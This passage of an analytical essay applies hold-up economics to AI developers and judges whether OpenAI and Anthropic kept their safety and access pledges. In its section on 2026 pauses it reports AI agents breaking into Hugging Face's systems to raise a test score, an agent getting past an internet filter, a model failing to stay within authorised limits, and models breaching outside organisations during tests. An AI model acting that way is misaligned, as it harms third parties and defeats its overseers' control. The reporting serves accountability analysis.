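| AI developer | Software adapted to one supplier's chips or cloud | Chip or cloud supplier | A higher price at renewal, or a long wait for new chips |
| Firm that builds on a model | Products and tests designed around that model | AI developer | Higher fees, tighter usage limits, or a competing product |
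| Researcher or evaluator | Knowledge of one developer's internal systems | AI developer | Less access, or new conditions on publishing |
| Data-centre firm | A site built to one developer's specifications | AI developer | A demand for lower rent once the building is finished |

A developer can have little bargaining power with its chip supplier but a lot with the firms that build on its models. If the supplier raises its prices, the developer may be able to pass some of the increase on to those firms, because they cannot switch to another developer at short notice.

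Dependence can also be mutual. A cloud company that has ordered thousands of chips for one developer needs that developer's business, so neither can easily end the relationship. An evaluator has some leverage if the developer has publicly promised an outside assessment, because the evaluator's withdrawal would embarrass the developer. That leverage is greatest just before the model's release and smaller afterward.

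### What ownership changes

Klein and colleagues concluded that when two assets depend heavily on each other, one party will tend to own both. Their examples include car companies, which own the dies that stamp their body parts. A die made for a Ford is of little use to anyone but Ford, so an independent owner would have to accept almost any price that covered the cost of running it.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, thought this explanation was incomplete, because a supplier who sells his company and becomes an employee is still self-interested. They argued that the sale changes who holds the *residual rights of control*, the right to decide anything about an asset that the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book and later wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press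 decides whether to do one. The publisher and printer will probably agree to print the copies, but the printer gets a larger share of the profit if he owns the press.

This affects how much each of them will invest beforehand. If the publisher buys the press, it has more reason to invest in the book, but the printer has less reason to invest in better printing. The publisher can't solve this by promising to overrule the printer only when that would be useful, because they couldn't describe those occasions in advance. Similarly, a developer that bought the data centre built for it would no longer fear a sudden demand from the landlord, but the centre's managers would have less reason to look for improvements.

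Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the definition of ownership to the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split would give the chef 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the customer, because the two of them can easily hire another skipper. An even split then gives the chef 120, so he learns the cuisine.

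The chef would also get 120 if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can spend 100 on planning better routes, which would be worth another 240 to the customer. Both will invest only if the customer owns the yacht, because if either of them owns it, the other needs the owner's permission as well as the customer's agreement. Giving an asset to someone indispensable can therefore be efficient, even if that person invests nothing.

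A researcher who wants to study a model's internals for a government institute may face the chef's problem. If only the developer can grant access, she needs both the developer's and the institute's agreement, and her share of the benefit may be too small to justify years of specialised training. If the institute had its own right of access to the model, she could bargain with only the institute. But Grossman and Hart's argument implies that a developer might invest less in its models if it had to give up some control over them.

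Holmström (1998), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains only why individuals own assets. Its logic suggests that each asset should be owned separately, to allow the most flexibility in setting people's incentives, but real companies own large collections of assets. The theory therefore better explains how control over a particular chip cluster or AI model affects investment than why large AI companies own so many of them.

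### When the developer runs a platform

Firms that build on a developer's models can face the same problem as a developer that builds on a supplier's chips. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models platforms that host AI agents built by outside firms. These agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as ordering supplies. To make a purchasing agent useful, a firm has to connect it to suppliers, teach it to handle exceptions and build up a record of completed tasks. Much of this work loses its value if the firm leaves the platform, because the platform holds the record and controls access to customers.

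The model has five stages:

1. The platform decides how much of its record a firm may take to another platform, and how reliable the evidence in that record will be.
2. A rival platform announces how much of such a record it will recognise.
3. The firms decide how much to invest in their agents.
4. The original platform sees what they have invested and sets its fees, its revenue shares and the rules for assigning tasks.
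5. Each firm stays, moves to the rival or, where the platforms permit it, uses both.

The platform can commit to letting firms take their records because this promise is limited and firms can check it. It can't commit to every future fee and task assignment, because the best choice may depend on computing costs, demand or whether an agent turns out to be unsafe. Xie assumes in the basic model that the platform uses this freedom to leave each firm with exactly its outside option, which it could do by raising fees or sending the firm fewer tasks.

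A firm therefore invests only as much as its outside option justifies. In Xie's numerical example, if a firm can take a share p of its record to a rival that recognises it, its investment is

e = (0.8 + 2p)/4.

If the firm can take nothing, it invests 0.2. When the evidence is fairly reliable, the platform makes the most profit at p = 0.42, and the firm then invests 0.41. From the same formulas, one can calculate that about 0.65 would be best for the platform and the firms together, before counting the costs of moving records. These figures only illustrate the model, and Xie did not fit them to a real platform.

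A platform can profit from making it easier for firms to leave, because the firms then invest more and the platform takes a smaller share of a larger income. It does not make leaving easy enough to bring about the best level of investment, because better outside options also let the firms keep more of the money. If firms would invest only slightly more in response, or if rivals would gain too much, the platform will not let departing firms take anything with them.

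Portability also depends on the rival platform, because the right to take records there adds nothing to a firm's outside option if the rival ignores them. Each platform may also wait for the other to pay for a common format, so that neither does. A rival that can change its rule for recognizing records after the firms have invested can hold them up too. More reliable evidence makes the rival more willing to accept a record but can make the original platform less willing to release it.

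A binding promise about fees would also protect the firms. Xie finds that portability becomes more attractive when computing costs are volatile, because it leaves the platform free to change its prices. A fee promise becomes more attractive when records contain private information or quickly go out of date. Neither protection necessarily leads to enough investment. For instance, an agent that handles payments may earn little but allow many other agents to complete purchases, and its builder has no reason to consider their gains when deciding how much to invest.

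Xie has not tested these predictions on real platforms, and the basic model leaves out price competition between similar platforms. A rise in fees alone would not prove hold-up, since the platform's own costs may have risen. Xie suggests giving newly admitted firms fee guarantees of randomly chosen lengths and comparing how much they invest before any fees change.

### Work that mainly benefits someone else

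Much safety work resembles the payment agent, because it mostly benefits people other than those who do it. An evaluator who spends months learning a developer's systems may help the developer avoid an accident, but the evaluator's own costs don't fall. Economists call an investment *cooperative* if it directly benefits the investor's trading partner, and *selfish* if it benefits the investor.

A fixed price works well for selfish investments. Suppose a testing firm agrees to examine a developer's model for 50 (again, the figures are invented). If the firm spends 5 on a faster method that saves it 10, it keeps the saving, so it will invest. But suppose the firm could spend 20 looking for subtler faults, which would make the test worth an extra 60 to the developer. It would still receive 50, so it would lose 20 by doing the better work.

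With no contract, the firm could do the better work first and bargain over the price later. It would get half of the extra 60, or 30, which is more than the 20 it spent. If the work cost 40, the firm would not do it with or without a fixed-price contract, even though the developer would gain 60. A bonus for a better test might solve the problem, but only if a court could verify that the test was better.

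Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, found that this problem extends well beyond fixed-price contracts. When investments are purely cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract leaves them no better off than bargaining after they have invested. The public is even worse placed, because it is usually not a party to the contract. Even a contract that fully rewarded the testing firm for the developer's gains would not reward it for protecting the public.

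Later work found exceptions to this result. Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* shows that contracts are generally valuable if the buyer and seller have different information. Che and Chung's *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (1999) finds that the rule for compensating a breach also matters. Expectation damages, which give the victim what it would have gained from the contract, lead to no cooperative investment. The testing firm, for example, has no reason to invest in making its work more useful to the developer, because doing so would not increase the lost profit it could recover. Reliance damages, which repay what the victim spent relying on the contract, lead to efficient investment if the parties can renegotiate. Damages agreed in advance do better than expectation damages but still do not lead to efficient investment.

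Repeated dealings can help too. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* (Itoh and Morita, 2011) considers investments that reduce what the investor could earn elsewhere. Suppose an evaluator could earn 30 from other clients. Specialising in one developer's systems would cost it 20 and lower its outside earnings to 10, because it would have no time to keep up with other developers' systems. The developer informally promises to pay 50. Once the evaluator has specialised, the developer could offer it 10 instead and save 40.

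If a contract guarantees the evaluator 30 and leaves the other 20 to trust, the developer can save only 20 by breaking its word, so a smaller loss of future business is enough to deter it. The guarantee would not work alone, because the evaluator could collect the 30 without specialising. Itoh and Morita's analysis implies that the guarantee would not help at all if specialising did not reduce the evaluator's outside earnings. A developer that wants outsiders to learn its systems should therefore guarantee at least what they give up by turning other clients away.

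### Does hold-up happen in practice?

Hold-up is hard to observe because companies that expect it try to avoid it, so economists have looked at how companies protect themselves, especially in the coal industry, where a power station may depend on one mine. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow, 1987) examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. Buyers and sellers committed themselves for longer when investments specific to their relationship mattered more, as the theory predicts.

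*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) largely confirmed this for one coal region, though one result went against the theory. A weakness of such studies is that companies choose their investments and contracts together, so a long contract may be a reason for a specific investment as well as a response to it. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) reduced this problem by studying how utilities bought coal before and after a 1990 change in American air-pollution law, and again found wide support for the theory. These results are good evidence that companies guard against hold-up, but they don't show how often hold-up would happen if companies didn't guard against it.

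The most famous real-world example of hold-up is much less well established. In 1919 General Motors (GM) agreed to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. According to Klein and colleagues, this commitment protected Fisher's investment in specialised machinery but left GM exposed to high prices. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6%, capped it at what other carmakers paid for similar bodies, and sent disputes to arbitration.

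Demand for closed bodies then grew far more than either GM or Fisher had expected. The definition of cost left out interest on capital, so the 17.6% markup had to cover it. As Fisher made more bodies with each unit of capital, its capital cost per body fell, but the markup stayed the same, and GM thought it was paying too much. Klein and colleagues also reported that Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

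Ronald Coase, whose work on why firms exist had inspired this research, disputed the story. Itoh and Morita report that he found Fisher had repeatedly invested in particular locations for GM before the takeover. In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber also rejected the hold-up account. They argued that the two companies had trusted each other and that GM wanted closer coordination and the Fisher brothers' management skills. Klein had already returned to the case in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), and he kept defending the hold-up account in later papers. He argued that the contract had worked until demand grew so much that Fisher gained more by exploiting the contract than it stood to lose.

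GM's shareholding is another reason to doubt that Fisher exploited the contract. GM had bought 60% of Fisher in 1919, so for every $100 that Fisher overcharged it, $60 of the extra profit belonged to GM. Klein and colleagues reply that the Fisher brothers still seemed to control the company. If so, the brothers could have refused to build a plant where GM wanted it, whatever GM's share of the profits. Even if Fisher exploited the contract, the disagreement over basic facts makes the case poor evidence that hold-up is common.

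Other companies have depended heavily on one partner for decades without a takeover. Coase's example was A.O. Smith, an independent maker of car frames that invested for more than 50 years in expensive equipment designed for its main customers, such as GM. Itoh and Morita also cite a study of Japanese carmakers' partner suppliers, which found that on average 30.6% of a supplier's equipment investment was useful to only one manufacturer. Those suppliers usually had no long-term price contract, but good work earned them better orders later. A chip supplier and an AI developer would have less reason to keep to such an arrangement if they expected the AI race to end soon.

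## Have AI developers kept their safety promises?

Few of AI developers' safety promises appear in a contract, which usually makes them harder to judge than a case like General Motors and Fisher Body, where economists have the contract and still disagree about whether Fisher exploited it. A verdict on an AI developer has to rest on what it wrote, what it later did and who can prove it.

A developer keeps a promise if it does what a reasonable reader would have expected from the wording. It openly revises a promise if it announces that new terms apply from now on, and reinterprets one if it claims to have meant something easier all along. It breaks a promise if it doesn't do what it promised when the time comes. Developers also make sacrifices for safety that they never promised to make. These are evidence of what a company is willing to do, but little evidence of whether its promises constrain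 it.

| Promise or act | What the developer did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of compute for alignment | Refused its alignment team's requests, according to several insiders, and later said that the pledge covered safety work generally | Reinterpreted, and broken if OpenAI owed the compute to the team |
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards for models that could help make biological weapons | Delayed a model for tests, then introduced the safeguards in 2025 | Kept |
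| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Replaced the pledge in 2026, before it came due | Openly revised |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | Refused to lift them for the Pentagon | Kept |
| Sixteen companies, 2023–24: eight commitments to the White House | Published evidence for only about half of what researchers looked for | Largely unproven |
| OpenAI, 2025: safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models | Paused some training in August 2026 | Partly kept |
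| Anthropic, 2026: training delay of at least six weeks | Announced it without having promised it | A fresh choice |

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for its Superalignment team, as most people understood it, lasted less than a year. In May 2024 the company disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, and moved them to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter and that researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's budget never came close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.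 McGrew, Murati and the company did not reply to Kahn's questions.

Because the budget was quarterly, OpenAI had to decide each quarter whether to keep its promise. Each time, the researchers had already joined, and the company could use the chips for a product instead.

Half a dozen people gave Kahn broadly the same account, all anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements then threatened to take from departing staff who criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this term and was removing it. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement confirms the shortage but gives no percentage.

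The sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting compute. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only leader with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If those five are right, the promise depended on one executive's standing in the company. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have set it aside.

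Nobody told the team how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed three possible readings: the team might get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI would have to provide 14% to 17% in the final year, which ends in July 2027, and could still keep its promise. The reporting that the team's budget never came close to 20% clearly contradicts only the first reading, because that budget might have been above or below 5%.

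In the summer of 2024, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that the company was still upholding it.

OpenAI's reply is partly fair. The original announcement expected many teams to contribute and did not explicitly assign the compute to the Superalignment team. But it introduced the team and the 20% compute commitment in the same sentence, and it reserved the compute for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The later term, "AI safety", is much broader and could include stopping today's chatbots from giving dangerous advice. "Multi-year" is also vaguer than the original four years. Each change made the promise easier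 to keep, and OpenAI made them after the researchers had relied on the earlier wording.

OpenAI seems to have reinterpreted its pledge. Most readers took the pledge as a promise to the team, and on that reading the evidence that OpenAI broke it is strong but not conclusive. OpenAI could refute that evidence by publishing how much compute the team received.

Two years later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported a different 20% figure, for OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models' behaviour. For every 100 units of compute that the system covers, OpenAI uses about 20 more on monitoring. This is a real use of compute for safety and would count towards the pledge as OpenAI described it to the senators, but it would hardly count towards the pledge as made in 2023, which was for research on a problem that nobody had solved.

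### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet provide the safeguards they required.

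This promise had some effect on a release in February 2025. Members of Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relayed reporting by Bloomberg, he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

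Amodei called the decision painful, but a week is a short delay. If the tests had shown that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the policy would have required Anthropic to weaken the model or hold it back until those safeguards were ready. Nobody knows how long the company would have waited under the same pressure from investors and rivals.

Anthropic kept this part of its promise by introducing those safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) says that it acted as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. It also says that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost to the business, so the company could easily afford them.

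The next levels looked much more expensive. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits the old pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such studies finish.

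Anthropic also blamed politics. In 2023 it had hoped that once models reached dangerous capabilities, governments would see the danger and coordinate a response, but they moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and growth. This worsened the third problem, that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft. RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

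Instead of dropping the pledge, the company could have defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, which it had left largely blank, so that it could easily comply. It considered this but decided that it would go against the spirit of the policy. That deserves some credit, because few outsiders would have noticed a weak definition, whereas everyone could see that the company had dropped the pledge.

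Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and on which it will grade its own progress. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more faults than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and what protects against the danger. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though the models Anthropic had in February did not yet require a review.

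Outsiders will therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks than before, but they no longer have a statement of what the company would do if those risks became too high. Anthropic can disclose in a Risk Report that its safeguards fall short of its own recommendations for the industry and still continue training.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" that it always planned to revise, and the policy's text confirms this. The company also changed the pledge before reaching the levels it was worried about, so it never refused to carry out a required pause.

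But people had relied on the promise in the meantime. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He does not say how many came because of the pause pledge, but it was the best-known part of the policy, and someone who took a job partly because of it could not undo that decision in 2026.

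Anthropic wrote exceptions into its promise and later broadened them. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. By 2026, according to Semafor, an exception applied if a competitor was close behind. People might not have trusted the promise in 2023 if it had included this last exception.

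The first exception covered a disaster that might never happen, whereas the last covers the normal state of the industry, in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A 2023 policy of "we will pause, unless we have serious competition" would have impressed very few recruits or legislators. By that standard, Anthropic's concern about competitors is the kind of temptation the pledge was supposed to guard against.

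Anthropic learned that its test thresholds were hard to apply, and it could have admitted that possibility at the start without much harm. This difficulty doesn't justify dropping its promise to pause, because in 2025 Anthropic had already dealt with it another way, by treating models as dangerous when it was unsure about them.

Anthropic openly revised its pledge rather than breaching it, but critics are right that the people who relied on it lost something. If revision was always allowed, as Anthropic's defenders argue, and the company could withdraw the pledge when keeping it became burdensome, then the pledge was never a credible commitment to bear that burden.

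### The Pentagon's demand

Two days after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude, although refusing was likely to cost it a great deal. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) said that Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved.

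The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label that also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

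This is the clearest case of an AI developer keeping a restriction under pressure. The other side made a specific demand, Anthropic's answer was public, and the punishment followed within days. The case counts against the view that Anthropic abandons its principles whenever they cost money.

The two decisions are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic could keep its limits on surveillance and weapons by saying no, whatever other developers did, whereas a pause would have to continue for months while rivals caught up. The limits were also easy to state, so staff and customers would have known at once if Anthropic had given in. By contrast, the company says it may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed ASL-4. This suggests that the precision of a promise matters a good deal, even when a developer's leaders are sincere.

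### Scoring many companies at once

OpenAI and Anthropic attract most of the attention, so their record may not be typical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) examined sixteen companies that had accepted the same eight commitments. Seven companies accepted them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple the following year. The commitments include testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, and telling users when content comes from an AI.

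The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and searched for public evidence that a company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54%, which means they had publicly shown only about half of what the researchers were looking for.

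A zero means that a company has published no evidence that the researchers could credit. The company may still protect its weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves. The list also includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, for which some of the commitments matter less than for developers of the most capable models. The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about conduct. Two years after the first companies made these promises, the public could not check nearly half of what they involved.

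OpenAI's first place also shows how much a company's score depends on which promises one counts. OpenAI made its White House commitments and its 20% pledge in the same month, but the pledge was not among the eight commitments, so refusing compute to the Superalignment team could not have lowered its score.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2026 edition, no company received more than a C+. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Comparing a company's conduct only with its current policy would not reveal such changes, because a company that lowers its standard and then meets it would appear to have kept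 its promise.

The letter grades are less useful for judging whether companies keep their word. In the 2025 editions, independent reviewers based the grades on public documents and companies' survey answers, and they considered the quality of a company's safety work as well as its honesty about that work. A developer that promised almost nothing would therefore get a poor grade even if it kept its word. Developers may also object that the institute is not neutral, because it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. But anyone can check the charge about weakened commitments by comparing the old and new versions of a policy, and at least for Anthropic, the comparison supports the charge.

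### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI added on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

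OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a model called Astra was likely to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A company that has such a model but lacks the safeguards ought to stop and build them, so to that extent OpenAI was keeping an earlier promise.

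But the framework did not say which training should stop or for how long. OpenAI chose the two weeks, decided what the pause covered and judged when its own protections were good enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that it had wanted "to take the time necessary to meet those standards". An outsider who read the framework in June could have predicted that something would happen if a model became Critical, but not what.

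Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar objection. He told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought that serious controls to prevent such incidents still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Five days before the company reported the pause, an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after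 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents both the pause and the decision to hold back the model as ways of meeting the company's safety standards. Of OpenAI's actions to date, holding back a finished model comes closest to what safety frameworks promise. But OpenAI's older pledge was about how dangerous a model's capabilities were, while the reported problem was that the model failed to obey limits. The decision therefore looks more like good judgement than like keeping a specific promise.

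The losses from the pauses are also uncertain. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The claim is plausible, because idle chips are expensive and rivals were still training. But OpenAI would also have had selfish reasons to pause, because its agents had just attacked another company and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. A pause under those conditions is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause when nothing has gone wrong.

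### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic says that its own delay fits that description. In mid-August, Constantin reported that the company saw no need to pause. At the end of that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced a several-week pause in its riskier reinforcement learning, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. It also promised to say more in the coming weeks about how it would help slow the industry down. It kept that modest promise in September, when Amodei published an essay on the subject.

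On November 30, in a second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

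Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work, on top of several dozen already moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they include some senior technical leaders, and that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The transfers may be better evidence of its commitment to safety than the delay of its next model. A developer can postpone a training run because its chips or data are not ready, but it has little reason to take senior engineers off its next product unless it wants the other work done.

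Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost development would equal about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace.

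No earlier promise required the delay. Version 3.0 had removed the pledge to pause, and even that pledge would have required Anthropic to stop only if its safeguards had fallen behind. Amodei says the company raised its own standard and then waited to meet it. If his account is complete, the delay was a more generous choice than the August pauses.

Outsiders have trouble confirming Anthropic's delay in pretraining a new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The post also notes that the delay was not news. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26 for its initial public offering in November, already said that the company had put off pretraining for more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures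 could slow the company down and cost it revenue.

The prospectus makes the delay easier to believe, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties, and it gains nothing by inventing a reason for them to pay less. Tech Trenches is cynical because Anthropic told investors about a risk and later told the public about its leadership on safety, but the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

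The share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, but that does not show whether the delay cost shareholders money. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for a month, so the price may already have reflected its cost. Funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day because the index was about to include it.

Anthropic's products reached customers on schedule in the meantime. The company released new models on September 22 and November 9, and the delay affects a model that would not have earned money for some time. It may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result. Mowshowitz, who has criticised the company at length, accepts that it sometimes does the right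 thing even when this hurts it in the near term. He adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

The November essay also contains new promises. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The company decides what qualifies, including in ambiguous cases such as using the model to make training more stable, which might improve safety, capability or both. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so the company could end it without breaking its word.

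Amodei made a much larger promise in the same essay, that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to recognise when it has reached that point, or to stop once it has. OpenAI similarly said on the same day that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Neither company named a test result or a date that would oblige it to act. Amodei seems to see the weakness of such promises, since he argued in his essay that voluntary commitments are not enough and that the law should require safeguards.

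## Have AI developers kept their promises of access?

Promises of access are easier to judge than promises about safety, as long as the developer said clearly what it would provide. Outsiders can hardly tell whether Anthropic really postponed a training run, but an evaluator knows within days whether it has the access it was promised, and a customer finds out even sooner when a model becomes unavailable.

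### The pledge to embed evaluators

For years, evaluators depended largely on developers' goodwill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from METR that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it some non-public access and free computing credits, but no formal commitments. Government testing institutes also relied on voluntary agreements. In 2024 the American and British institutes' first joint test found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "answers that should have been prevented" when testers tried to get round its restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The American institute published this finding, so even limited access can reveal things a developer might prefer to keep quiet.

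But testing a model just before its release can miss a lot. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by sending the model questions.

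On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing evaluators inside the company with access similar to employees', and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company had signed an agreement with an evaluator under the new pledge, so they still had to work out what "employee-like access" would mean.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed an answer in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk candidly with staff one to one. Under the proposal, companies could withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They could also remove some material from published findings, but only temporarily and to protect interests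 such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

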